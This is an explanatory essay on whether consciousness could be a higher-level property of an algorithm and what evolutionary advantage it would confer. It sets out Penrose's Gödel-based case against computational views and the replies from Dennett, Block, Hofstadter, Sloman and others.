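# Could consciousness be a higher-level property of an algorithm, and what selective advantage would it give?

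## What is the claim, and what problem does evolution raise for it?

Some philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists hold that consciousness is a higher-level property of an algorithm. In their view, the brain carries out a complex computation, and conscious experience belongs to an abstract level of that computation, much as a program's strategy belongs to a level above the circuits of the computer that runs it. A higher-level property is one that a system has because of how its parts are organised, and that no part has on its own. For instance, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards.

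The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1989), in his review of Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*, described the view that human consciousness is the effect of a complex computation that brains perform mechanically. Much of the view's appeal comes from the history of biology. In Edge's *The Computational Perspective*, Dennett recalled that growth, self-repair and reproduction had been deep mysteries a century earlier, and argued that they turned out to be what trillions of moving parts do when something like an algorithm organises them. Perhaps experience will be explained in the same way.

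The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1990) asked what selective advantage consciousness gives, that is, how it helps its bearers leave more offspring than otherwise similar rivals without it. The question is awkward for a computational view because an algorithm would seem to produce the same behaviour whether or not anything was felt.

### Experience and access

The word "consciousness" has several meanings, and the problem concerns only one of them. Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, and much of the later literature follows it. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A creature has it when there is something it is like for that creature to be in a state, such as pain. Block admitted that he could not define it without circularity and could only point to examples. Access consciousness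 is the availability of information to a system for reasoning, report and the control of action. Report is the least important of these three uses, since Block wanted to allow that chimpanzees, which have no language, have access-conscious states.

Suppose someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon, when they could remark on it or shut the window because of it. A sceptic can reply that the brain registered the drill before noon without the person experiencing it. In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) treat the distinction between experience and access as conceptual, since the two may be aspects of a single biological phenomenon.

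Selection would favour access because an animal that can use what it perceives in deciding where to run does better than one that cannot. Block set out to show that it is a mistake to credit experience with this advantage without further argument. Patients with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they guess reliably about some features of what is there. They cannot reason from that information or act on it unprompted. Their handicap does not show that experience makes information usable, because they apparently lack both experience of the stimulus and access to it, and either loss could be the cause. LeDoux (2025) states the general point in the title, *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*.

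### One chess program, three descriptions

An algorithm is a step-by-step mechanical procedure for working towards an answer from given input. A chess program is one example, and Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess-playing computer to show that one can describe a single machine in several ways. Suppose the opponent's bishop attacks the program's queen, and the program blocks the attack with a pawn.

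The same move by a chess program can be described at different levels. One description mentions only transistors, tiny switches that open and close in vast numbers until a signal redraws the pawn on the screen. Another is in machine code, the processor's elementary instructions, such as fetching the number at an address, comparing it with another number, and jumping to a different instruction if it is smaller. Some of those numbers are scores for positions that might arise a few moves ahead, and positions in which the queen has been lost score badly. A third description is that the program is guarding its queen. Each level has its own kinds of parts and its own regularities, and each leaves out the detail below it.

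When a chess computer guards its queen, the whole system does the guarding over many steps. No single transistor does it, and no line of code need contain an instruction to do it. Describing the machine as guarding its queen is still useful for prediction. Dennett observed that tracing the energies through the circuits would in principle predict the next move, but would take an enormous amount of work. An opponent can often predict the move immediately by asking what would be most rational, given the machine's goals and information. The physical description is more useful when something breaks, because knowing that the machine guards its queen doesn't help anyone predict what it will do with flood water in it. Dennett regarded the choice of description as a practical matter. Whether the higher levels are features of the machine or conveniences of the observer is a separate dispute.

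The same program can run on another make of computer, with different transistors and different machine code, and it will still guard its queen. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that many different physical arrangements can each suffice for the same higher-level property. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that the system really carries out. It takes some care to say what counts as really carrying out a computation. Penrose asked whether bits of matter must go through every step, or whether a printed description of the procedure would be enough.

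*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) reports that philosophers such as David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini think whether a physical system implements an algorithm depends on causes, mechanisms or what would have happened otherwise. By that standard, a laptop implements a chess program partly because it would have replied differently to a different move, while a printed record of the game does not implement the program because it cannot reply to any move. Hilary Putnam and John Searle thought that no such standard works, and that which algorithm a physical system carries out depends on how an observer interprets it.

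People can also easily confuse what a system computes with how it computes it. For example, bubble sort and merge sort are different algorithms that produce the same sorted list. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order until the whole list is sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the sorted halves. Campero and colleagues use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses to solve it, and the physical implementation.

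### Functionalism

Functionalism applies multiple realisation to the mind. It defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) offers a deliberately crude account of pain. Pain is whatever state bodily injury typically causes and that makes the creature feel anxious, believe its body is harmed, want the state to stop, and wince or moan unless a stronger desire intervenes. If the firing of certain nerve fibres plays that role in humans, humans are in pain when those fibres fire. A silicon-based Martian with a quite different inner state in the same role would also be in pain.

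Putnam's version, from the 1960s, took its form from the theory of computation. A table of instructions describes the creature, and every entry in the table reads:

*If the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>.*

A mental state is one of the S's in the table, identified only by its place there. This was an advance on behaviourism, which tried to equate each mental state with a tendency to behave in some way. The belief that it will rain leads people to take their umbrellas only if they also want to stay dry. The table can represent this because what the machine does depends on its present state as well as its input. Most functionalists have since given up Putnam's format, in which each S is a state of the whole system at once, and now define mental states through a network of many interacting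 states.

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Campero and colleagues point out that this can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the right computation means the right outputs for each input, so anything that behaves exactly like a conscious creature is conscious. On the second, it means the right algorithm, so two systems could behave alike while only one of them was conscious, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps. The claim that experience is a higher-level property of an algorithm is a version of the second reading, which makes it harder to explain what selective advantage consciousness would give.

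### What a trait does and why it spread

Biologists mean at least two things by the function of a trait, and Mikhalevich (2025) distinguishes them in *Consciousness at sea*. The proximate function is what the trait does for an organism during its lifetime. The adaptive, or ultimate, function is the contribution to survival and reproduction that explains why the trait evolved.

A trait's current use can differ from the reason it first evolved, as feathers show. Most living birds use their wing feathers to fly, and the feathers' asymmetry and curvature help generate lift and avoid turbulence. But feathers are older than powered flight. Fitch and colleagues cite fossils of feathered dinosaurs, and Mikhalevich mentions the possibility that selection first favoured feathers because they kept animals warm. The ostrich's ancestors flew, but it may now use its wing feathers for display or to control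 its body temperature. Someone who inferred the history of those feathers from their current use alone would get it wrong.

Discovering what experience does in a living human would not by itself explain why experience spread. It may be an adaptation, which spreads because one of its effects helps its bearers reproduce, or a by-product (a spandrel), which spreads because it is tied to a selected trait. Biologists often presume that a trait is an adaptation when it is complex and takes many resources to maintain, since such a trait would be unlikely to last without some benefit. Mikhalevich argues that even this presumption is not yet justified for consciousness, because we still lack independent evidence that it is complex or takes many resources to maintain.

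### The puzzle in four claims

The evolutionary problem comes down to four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Natural selection favoured experience.
2. Natural selection favours a trait only through the trait's effects on behaviour or body.
3. An algorithm that the brain carries out fixes the brain's behaviour.
4. Experience is distinct from the carrying out of that algorithm, and adds nothing to its steps.

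By (3), the algorithm and the input from the senses together determine everything the brain does, including the signals it sends to the muscles, glands and heart. By (4), experience plays no part in determining any of this, so if it were removed and the algorithm kept running, the animal would behave exactly as before. Experience therefore has no effect on behaviour or the body, so by (2) selection cannot have favoured it, and (1) is false. The argument still holds if the brain is partly random. Putnam allowed for programs that fix only the probability of each output, but experience would not change those probabilities.

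Claim (2) is the hardest to give up because it is little more than a definition of selection. Fitch and colleagues hold that selection acts only on the outward consequences of cognition, so it cannot act on inner content that has none. Anyone who takes the brain to be a computer adopts claim (3) as a working assumption. The first half of (4) rests on how experience appears to the person having it, since a complete list of computational steps seems to leave out how pain feels. Physiological explanations leave a similar gap. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that synchronised oscillations at 35 to 75 hertz in the sensory cortex are the basis of experience, but Block remarked that no one could explain why those oscillations should feel like anything.

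Penrose rejects (3). He believes that conscious judgement follows no algorithm, and that a conscious animal can therefore do things that no computation could.

Functionalists reject (4), but not everyone who calls experience computational can do the same. Penrose, stating the view he opposed, wrote that carrying out an algorithm might "evoke (or be?)" conscious awareness, and whether (4) can be rejected depends on which verb is right. If carrying out the algorithm is the experience, then experience has whatever effects the algorithm has, and pain makes an animal pull its paw away in the same sense that guarding the queen makes the program push its pawn. If the algorithm only evokes experience as a further thing, (4) may still be true. Campero and colleagues note that Chalmers has argued that the right computation might suffice for consciousness even if experience is something over and above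 the physical, as dualists hold. The claim that computation is enough for consciousness therefore does not solve the puzzle by itself.

A functionalist who identifies consciousness with a higher-level property of an algorithm still has to explain why selection would favor a conscious algorithm over an unconscious one with the same outputs. The conscious algorithm might be faster or use less energy. Merge sort and bubble sort, for example, produce the same sorted list, but merge sort is faster when the list is long. Similarly, an animal whose brain reaches the same decision sooner, or with less energy, has an advantage that selection can act on.

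By-product theorists accept (2), (3) and (4) but deny (1). *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) describes two such positions: experience may have arisen as a side effect of useful traits, such as complex brains, or it may have persisted by chance. Epiphenomenalists, who hold that physical events cause experience but that it has no physical effects, must also deny (1).

The remaining group accepts that experience is distinct from the algorithm but gives it causal powers of its own, and so rejects only the second half of (4). Some of them are dualists. Others could borrow Block's comparison of experience to the water in a hydraulic computer, which calculates using flowing water. The water is not the algorithm, but the machine does not work without it. An electrical computer could run the same program without water, but that would not show that the water in the hydraulic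 computer does nothing. If experience powers the brain's computation in this way, selection could have favoured it as the means by which brains like ours carry out the algorithm's steps. It would then matter whether some unfelt substitute could have done the same job as efficiently, and Block thought too little was known about experience to tell.

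## What did Penrose ask, and what was his own answer?

At the start of the last chapter of *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), *Where Lies The Physics of Mind?*, Penrose asked what selective advantage consciousness confers on those who have it. He considered this more scientific than the usual questions about mind and body, which are how a brain can give rise to consciousness and how a conscious decision can move matter that already obeys physical laws. He noted that his question assumes that science can describe consciousness and that consciousness does something helpful, so that an otherwise equivalent creature without it would behave less effectively.

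Penrose expected supporters of strong AI, his name for computational functionalism, to reject these assumptions and to regard consciousness as a passive accompaniment of any sufficiently elaborate control system. Functionalists who identify experience with running the algorithm would not accept this description of their view, but Penrose attacked the idea of passive accompaniment first.

### From the cerebellum to judgement

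In 1990 Penrose summarised the book in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which printed the summary with 37 commentaries and his response. He started from the premise that consciousness presumably evolved because it made animals behave in more advantageous ways. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, performs extremely complex tasks, but apparently without consciousness. Penrose asked why the cerebellum is not conscious if complex control is enough to produce consciousness.

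Penrose estimated that the cerebellum has perhaps half as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, which most researchers associate with conscious perception and thought. Later counts strengthen his point, putting about 69 billion of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons in the cerebellum and only about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. A large number of neurons doing complicated work is evidently not enough for consciousness, unless the cerebellum has experiences that it cannot report. But a computational functionalist can answer that the cerebellum runs the wrong algorithm for consciousness.

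Penrose found another clue in learned skills. Someone learning a new action has to think about it, but with practice the action passes to unconscious control, which is faster and more accurate. So consciousness seems to matter most when a person has no established rule to follow. Penrose also noted that people describe activities that need consciousness with phrases such as "common sense", "understanding" and "judgement of truth", and activities that don't need it with words such as "automatic" and "programmed". He took this as a sign that conscious thinking is not algorithmic. This is weak evidence because, as Chalmers pointed out in his commentary, a process can consist of rule-governed steps in the neurons even if it feels nothing like rule-following to the person thinking.

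Penrose answered that consciousness enables an animal to make nonalgorithmic judgements about how to behave, which he called inspired guesswork. He took accounts by the mathematician Henri Poincaré and the composer Mozart of how they worked to show that the unconscious mind produces ideas and conscious judgement decides which are good. He saw the same ability to survey a whole situation at once in someone deciding what to have for dinner.

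A nonalgorithmic process is one that no computer could properly simulate, however much time and memory it had. Such a process need not be random or lawless. Penrose (1996), in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, gave the example of equations to be solved in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no single procedure can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. If the next state of a toy universe always depended on whether some such equation had a solution, its future would be completely fixed, but no computer could predict it.

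Penrose did not think that the known laws of physics supply any process of this kind that a brain could use. He looked for one in a future theory of what happens between the quantum scale of atoms and the everyday scale of cricket balls, and later suggested that it operates in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. He said his case did not depend on these guesses, but he still had to show that some human thinking is nonalgorithmic, and he turned to mathematics for that.

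### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that a machine could apply without understanding them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F that includes enough arithmetic, a sentence G(F) about whole numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove it. Suppose F is sound, meaning it proves only truths. If F proved G(F), then G(F) would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood. So F does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

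Penrose used this result as follows:

1. Suppose mathematicians judge mathematical truth by an algorithm. Any such algorithm is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. If they know that F is sound, they can go through Gödel's reasoning and so know that G(F) is true.
3. F cannot prove G(F), so they know a mathematical truth that F cannot reach. This contradicts the supposition that F captures how they judge truth.
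4. So if mathematicians do use an algorithm, they cannot know that it is sound.

He found this last possibility incredible. He argued that mathematicians accept a proof only because they can break it down into simple, obvious steps, and that they do not defer to rules nobody can understand. The philosopher John Lucas had published a similar argument about a single person in 1961. Penrose applied his to the whole mathematical community, reasoning that a correct proof that convinces one mathematician will convince the others once they understand it.

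Many of the commentators attacked (2). To learn that G(F) is true, one has to know that F is sound, or at least consistent, and people may not know this about all the mathematics they use. The logician George Boolos accepted that we can see this for elementary arithmetic. For ZF, a standard system of set theory sufficient for almost all of mathematics, he thought we can see only a conditional truth: if ZF is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his system until June 1902, when a letter from Bertrand Russell showed him a contradiction in it. Boolos asked how anyone could be sure of being better placed than Frege was before the letter arrived. Martin Davis, another logician, added that an algorithm can produce the Gödel sentence for any given axioms. Insight would be needed only to see that the axioms are consistent, and the insight of several great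 logicians had failed at that task.

Penrose replied that his critics had misunderstood his argument. He claimed that the step from F to G(F) is as good as any other step in mathematics, not that people can see, for any given F, that G(F) is true. Anyone who trusts F enough to believe what it proves must also believe G(F), although F's rules cannot derive it. Adding the step to the rules does not remove the problem, because it creates a larger system, F\*, that cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

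This reply shows that no fixed set of rules contains everything that follows from trusting those rules, but it does not show that people escape this limit. A program could also trust a set of axioms and infer their Gödel sentence, and it too would always have another such step to take. Penrose can distinguish mathematicians from such a program only if mathematicians know that their own methods, taken as a whole, are sound.

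Penrose (1996) tried to supply this in answering critics of his second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind*. Suppose that F captures every method of proof available to an idealised human mathematician. The mathematician reasons that F must then be sound, because mathematicians rely on these methods. So F with the added statement "I am F" must be sound too, and the Gödel sentence of that enlarged system must be true. But the enlarged system cannot prove this sentence, and the mathematician has just worked out that it follows from being F, so the mathematician is not F.

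Chalmers objected that no reasoner can consistently know itself to be sound. Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner claims only that given computations will never stop. He described an imaginary reasoner that always gets such claims right and can safely believe in its own soundness, but he acknowledged that it is not a computer. By another of Gödel's theorems, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if mathematicians really know that all their methods are sound, they are not running an algorithm. The critics think that mathematicians only trust their methods, for good but fallible reasons, and an algorithm could do that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in *Can computers become conscious?* that he judges which systems are consistent by fumbling trial and error. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program from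 doing the same.

Penrose recognised that step (4) also leaves a gap. Mathematicians might all be using an algorithm, which he called X, whose soundness they can never know. He admitted that this was mathematically possible but thought it exceedingly unlikely. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield saw nothing unlikely in it, because an algorithm in the brain could be too complicated for anyone to survey even though the proofs people write with its help are clear. Penrose's case against X therefore depends partly on biology, since if brains run X, natural selection must somehow have produced it.

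### Could natural selection improve an algorithm?

Penrose gave two reasons to doubt that selection could produce such an algorithm. The first is that programs are fragile. A random change to the specification of a Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer, would almost certainly make it useless, whereas evolution needs changes that alter it only slightly. The second is that selection acts only on an algorithm's output, not on the ideas that make it work. Two algorithms can give the same answers in nearly every case even though only one of them is correct. Penrose thought that selecting algorithms by their answers alone would be hopelessly inefficient.

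Some programming languages are fragile in this way. In machine code, changing one digit in an instruction can send the processor to the wrong part of memory and crash the program. But the fragility depends on how the program is represented. Thomas Breuel, an AI researcher, pointed out in his commentary that in many artificial neural networks the program consists of numerical weights on the connections between simple units, and that small changes to these weights change the network's behavior only slightly. A Turing machine can compute anything that such a network can.

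Genetic programming, which computer scientists developed around the time of this exchange, applies the same lesson to ordinary programs. It stores each program as a tree of operations. The formula (x × x) + 3, for instance, is a tree with a plus sign at the top, x × x on one branch and 3 on the other. A mutation replaces a whole branch with another complete branch. Replacing 3 with x + 1, for example, gives (x × x) + (x + 1). The result always runs, and for some inputs its answers are close to the old ones. The computer tests many such variants, keeps those with the best outputs without any information about why they work, and mutates or recombines them again.

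Genes have some of this robustness too. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and several triplets stand for the same amino acid, so many single-letter mutations leave the protein unchanged. Genes also guide the growth of a brain that then adjusts its own connections through experience, rather than listing the steps of the adult brain's computation. These facts rebut the general argument that random changes could only wreck an algorithm for human reasoning, but they don't show that selection produced one.

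Among the commentaries, "Selecting for the con in consciousness", by the physiologist Deborah Hodgkin and the zoologist Alasdair Houston, dealt most fully with evolution. They replied that Penrose's objection to selection on outputs would count against evolution in general. An animal's genes are in effect an algorithm, and its body and behaviour are the output. Selection acts only on the output, yet the genes still evolve. Hodgkin and Houston cited computer models of evolving molecules, and the genetic algorithms that John Holland had used since the 1970s to search for good solutions to many kinds of problems.

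They did accept that selection can leave hidden faults. A herring gull's rules for what to roll back into its nest work well enough on a normal beach, but when experimenters offer it a suitable wooden egg, it may prefer that to its own. Selection could not correct the rules for a situation that gulls hardly ever met.

This example also supports Penrose's argument. He said in his response that the mathematical community makes extraordinarily few mistakes, even in subjects far removed from experience. If mathematicians relied on rules that evolved for survival, one might expect those rules to fail as badly as the gull's rules fail with wooden eggs, because our ancestors hardly ever met problems in higher mathematics. Hodgkin and Houston had suggested that mathematicians make so few mistakes because they can check one another's insights against a large body of shared theory. Even Niels Abel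 and Évariste Galois, two of the greatest mathematicians of the nineteenth century, each believed for a time that he had found a general solution for equations of the fifth degree, which does not exist. The community's accuracy may therefore owe much to checking, and a computer can check a fully written-out proof.

Dennett had made a related objection in his review of the book. Chess programs regularly achieve checkmate, even though no practical algorithm guarantees it. They run algorithms for playing legal chess that happen to be very good at winning. Similarly, the brain might run an algorithm for staying alive that happens, through a long series of by-products, to be very good at recognising sound arguments and mathematical truths. That algorithm would not guarantee success, but evolution did not require it to.

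Penrose found this implausible. He argued that selection favoured creatures that could understand things, because understanding is useful for both designing mammoth traps and doing abstract mathematics. It did not favour an algorithm that was good for designing traps and then turned out to be good for mathematics. He agreed that robust algorithms would suit natural selection better than ordinary Turing machine specifications, but still could not see how selection could arrive at X. He also denied having serious doubts about natural selection. He said that his remark in the book that evolution seems to work better than it "ought" to referred to the way physical laws favour the formation of complex, organised structures, which gives selection more to act on.

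Both men say that an ability which evolved for practical problems later turned out to work for mathematics. They disagree about whether that ability is algorithmic, and knowing that it evolved for tasks like building mammoth traps doesn't settle the question. Penrose's only rigorous reason for thinking that understanding is nonalgorithmic was the Gödel argument. According to Aaronson, Penrose proposed in a 2016 talk to drop that argument and rely on evolution instead. Penrose argued that an algorithm for producing mathematical truths would not have helped anyone escape a sabre-toothed tiger, so selection must have given us a general capacity for understanding, and that understanding is not algorithmic. Without the Gödel argument, almost nothing supports that last step. Aaronson replied that claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. He added that if selection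 had favoured theorem-proving for its own sake, we would expect only a few unusual people to have a passion for it, which is roughly what we find.

### Does the advantage belong to consciousness?

Even if Penrose is right that some human judgement is nonalgorithmic, he still has to show that this judgement needs consciousness. Otherwise selection could have favoured the judgement without the experience. He believed that genuine understanding requires consciousness, but in his response he conceded that his case was weaker here. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet had suggested that much unconscious mental activity could also be nonalgorithmic. On reflection Penrose thought he might well agree, because the physics he had in mind would operate whether or not anyone was conscious. Consciousness must then have some special role among nonalgorithmic processes, and he could only guess what it was.

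This weakens his answer to the question about selection, because if unconscious processes can also go beyond computation, that ability does not distinguish conscious animals from unconscious ones. Aaronson made the point with an oracle, an imaginary device that gives correct answers to problems no computer can solve. An oracle would seem as robotic as any computer, and adding one to a brain would upgrade its hardware but leave experience as mysterious as before. In his commentary, Jan Zytkow raised the same difficulty for every physical account, including Penrose's, by imagining an unconscious lookalike that behaves exactly as we do.

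Among the other commentators, Butterfield thought experience might bring no advantage itself but come with something useful, like the weight of a polar bear's coat. Penrose disagreed, because he held that consciousness is needed for understanding. The neurophysiologist John Eccles suggested a different advantage. He proposed that no system in the brain combines the many separate results of visual processing, and that the mind combines them in a unified experience, which would be highly advantageous to an animal. This relies on the claim that the brain cannot combine them, which Eccles inferred from the lack of any known mechanism.

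Hodgkin and Houston's title refers to their suggestion that part of what consciousness does may be to persuade its owner that there is something special about it. An animal whose emotions and motives included a belief in its own special importance might gain a clear selective advantage. An ordinary algorithm could produce this belief, and creatures that held it would be very reluctant to admit that any other kind of thing was conscious. Penrose did not address this suggestion in his response. It explains why selection might favour a belief about consciousness, but leaves open whether an animal has to feel anything to hold that belief.

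### What machine proofs do to the argument

Penrose expected consciousness to have effects that outsiders could observe. He wrote in 1990 that computation could never properly simulate even the outward manifestations of consciousness. He counted a process as algorithmic if a general-purpose computer could run it. He explicitly included neural networks, systems that learn from experience, and programs that make random choices, since a computer can imitate randomness well enough for the purpose.

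Today's AI systems are algorithmic by this test, and by late 2026 they had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This is a serious problem for an advantage that was supposed to be clearest in mathematics. If an algorithm can find proofs at this level, an animal does not need nonalgorithmic judgement to find them. It would not help Penrose to say that the AI systems are conscious, because he denies that computation can produce consciousness, and if it can, consciousness does not need anything nonalgorithmic.

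The proofs do not refute the Gödel argument, which concerns what a fixed, sound set of rules can never prove. A program that proves a hard theorem from accepted axioms uses only such rules. Even a program that listed every proof in order of length would eventually reach every theorem that follows from the axioms. The new systems have shown that algorithms can search for proofs well enough to succeed in a reasonable time. A defender of Penrose can still say that people use nonalgorithmic insight when they recognise that the axioms are sound.

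That defence makes the evolutionary question harder to answer. Few people ever think about the soundness of axioms, and our ancestors' survival didn't depend on it. Penrose said that if the nonalgorithmic quality of thought appeared only in sophisticated mathematics, natural selection would never have produced it. His argument therefore needed it to operate also when someone devised a trap or an ape saw how to use a tool. Hodgkin and Houston doubted that even the apes' behaviour required insight, and cited an experiment in which pigeons solved a problem with apparent insight. They asked whether anyone who saw a pigeon or an ant do such a thing would accept insight as the explanation or look for simpler rules.

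A defender can also argue that AI systems learned from a vast amount of human-written mathematics, so the original work may have come from human understanding. Penrose said something similar in 1990, when he called it cheating for a human to intervene in a learning system and modify it. But human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors' proofs, and an open problem has no known proof to copy.

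The defender's safest position is that engineers could build these systems, but natural selection might have had no route to an algorithm as good. Brains might then have come to rely on nonalgorithmic understanding because evolution could reach it. The way AI systems learn counts somewhat against this. Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, guided by a score for its outputs, and nobody writes in the ideas that make it work. The comparison with evolution is imperfect, because training usually calculates which way to change each weight, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help. Still, it is hard to argue that improvement guided by outputs could never produce an algorithm that is good at mathematics. The defender also needs evidence that brains use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and Aaronson saw no compelling reason to believe that any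 such process exists.

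## Why think that experience belongs to an abstract level of computation?

Even if a computer could reproduce everything the brain does, experience might still depend on what the brain is made of. A simulated stomach digests nothing, and a simulated brain might likewise feel nothing. Anyone who places experience at an abstract level needs a reason to think it differs from digestion in this respect. Douglas Hofstadter, Dennett and Aaron Sloman each describe a level at which thinking and selfhood appear, and look for consciousness there. Chalmers argues more directly that experience could not change while the brain's organisation stayed the same.

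### Hofstadter's symbols

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, set out his view in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Nenu (2022) explains in *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind* that Hofstadter describes the brain at the levels of particles, neurons, symbols and the mind. A symbol in his sense is the brain's version of a concept. It consists of many neurons that fire together in a particular pattern when someone, for example, sees or thinks about a dog. Symbols overlap, and each can be more or less active. A thought is a sequence of symbols becoming active. The smell of smoke might activate the symbol for fire, and then the one for the toast under the grill.

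Someone who recorded only the firing of single neurons would miss the toast, just as someone who recorded only transistors would miss the threat to the chess program's queen. Hofstadter also gives an evolutionary reason to expect symbols. Animals that are bad at classifying food, predators or mates leave few offspring, so selection favours brains whose patterns of activity match the categories that matter to the animal. An animal is always part of its own surroundings, so it should have at least a rough category for itself.

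In humans this category has grown into what Nenu calls the self-symbol, the most complex symbol in the brain. It draws on memories of the person's life and registers which other symbols are active, so it has to include symbols for symbols. Hofstadter wrote that this monitoring of the brain by a part of itself seems to resemble the sensation we call consciousness. The word "I" refers back to the whole system, but the self-symbol carries no information about neurons. Science News' *Self as Symbol* compares it to a map of Texas, which shows no grass or asphalt and stays the same when a new pothole opens in Dallas. People therefore think of their "I" as the thing that makes their decisions. Hofstadter regards it as a useful shorthand for countless tiny events, according to Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*. He thinks selfhood comes in degrees, and half-jokingly proposed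 measuring it in hunekers, with 100 for an average human and a tiny fraction of one for a mosquito.

Hofstadter models this self-reference on Gödel's theorem, which Penrose used for the opposite purpose. Gödel gave every formula a code number, so that a formula about numbers could also be about formulas. The rules of arithmetic deal only with numbers, but at a higher level of description one of the formulas is about itself. In the same way, each neuron only responds to the signals that reach it, but a pattern of neural activity can be about the brain that contains it. Hofstadter calls this a strange loop, because moving up through the levels eventually leads back to the start. He thinks that in the brain the loop exists only among the symbols. The neurons that produce the symbols are outside it, just as M. C. Escher is outside his print *Drawing Hands*, in which two hands appear to draw each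 other.

Nenu doubts that the comparison with Gödel helps. Gödel gave exact instructions for constructing his sentence, whereas Hofstadter gives none for making a self-symbol out of neurons and largely assumes that there is one. Showing that a system monitors itself also doesn't show that it feels anything. A laptop's operating system lists the processes running on it, including its own, and few people think that this makes the laptop feel anything. Hofstadter could reply that such a list is far too crude, but he would then have to explain what a richer one adds. His account makes it plausible that thoughts about oneself belong to a level above neurons, but it gives less reason to think that the pain of a burn does.

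### Dennett's serial machine

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett compared the conscious mind to a virtual machine, a machine that exists as a pattern of activity in another machine. An old games console, for example, can exist as a running program on a modern laptop. The console has its own memory and instructions, although no component of the laptop is a console. Most computers follow John von Neumann's design, in which a processor carries out instructions one after another. The brain has billions of neurons active at once, but conscious thoughts seem to come one at a time, so Dennett concluded that the brain's parallel hardware runs a roughly serial virtual machine.

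In *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1993) describes how this could happen without a central processor. The brain contains many specialist circuits, which evolved for tasks such as ducking, recognising faces and picking berries. They work at the same time and produce fragments of interpretation, which he calls drafts. Most drafts soon disappear. Some gain influence when several specialists form a temporary coalition, and then another coalition takes over. The stream of thought is this succession of coalitions.

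Part of the organisation is innate, but people also discover habits of thought for themselves or learn them from others, mostly through language. Muttering "keys, wallet, phone" on the way out of the house, for example, is a learned routine. Dennett called human consciousness a huge complex of memes, units of culture that people copy from one another, in a passage reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Dennett (1992) quotes* (2009). If he is right, much of the program came from culture, although natural selection produced the specialists and the ability to learn.

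Dennett supported this picture with an illusion called colour phi. Experimenters flash a red spot and then a green spot a short distance away, and people report seeing one spot that moves and turns green on the way. But the brain has no information about the green spot until it appears. The brain may delay the experience until it has filled in the movement, or people may first experience two separate spots before the brain immediately replaces that memory with one of a moving spot. Dennett argued that both explanations fit everything people could report, and that the people themselves could not tell them apart either.

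He concluded that there is no place in the brain where information arrives and becomes conscious. Once a circuit has detected red, no inner audience has to detect it again. In his view, whether the information becomes conscious depends on how it later affects the rest of the system, for instance by influencing speech or memory. That would be a fact about the brain's organisation. But someone who regards experience as a definite event can reply that one of the two explanations is true even if nobody can find out which.

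Dennett also denied that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, exist, if these are meant to be something more than a person's dispositions to react. He imagined a computer with a camera that has to judge whether Santa Claus's suit is a darker red than the stripes on the American flag. The computer could give each shade a number and subtract one from the other, which requires no inner redness, and Dennett thought that people don't need any either. He did not place felt qualities at the level of the virtual machine, because he held that nothing more needs explaining once the machine explains what people do, say and believe about their experience. Readers who are certain that pain has a felt quality will think he has explained access consciousness and left out experience.

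### Sloman's architecture

In *The emperor's real mind*, a review of Penrose's book, the philosopher and AI researcher Sloman (1992) argued that Penrose and Searle were wrong to treat the algorithm as the central notion in AI. He thought that a system is intelligent because of how it does things, and that its architecture matters more than any algorithm. An architecture consists of a system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts affect one another while they are all running.

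A delivery robot might have one part that plans the route, another that watches for obstacles, and a third that stops the planner if it has spent too long on one problem. Each part may follow an algorithm, and a single processor could run all three by switching between them. But the sequence of steps would be different each time somebody walked in front of the robot, and a list of those steps would be a poor guide to what kind of machine it is. A description of the architecture would show that obstacles interrupt planning and that the robot has information about its own planning. A robot with the same planning algorithm but without the third part could get stuck and be unable to detect it.

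Sloman holds that virtual machines are real and have states of their own. A running word processor, for example, may have an unsaved document and a half-finished spelling check. Programmers look for faults at this level, although a physicist could describe every electron in the laptop without using the concept of an unsaved document.

Sloman and the cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley developed these ideas into virtual machine functionalism. Unlike the machine in Putnam's table, a virtual machine can be in many states at once. These states change independently, and some may never show in its behaviour. For example, a chess program can evaluate a sacrifice and reject it without showing this on the screen. Two systems that always behave alike could therefore have different mental states.

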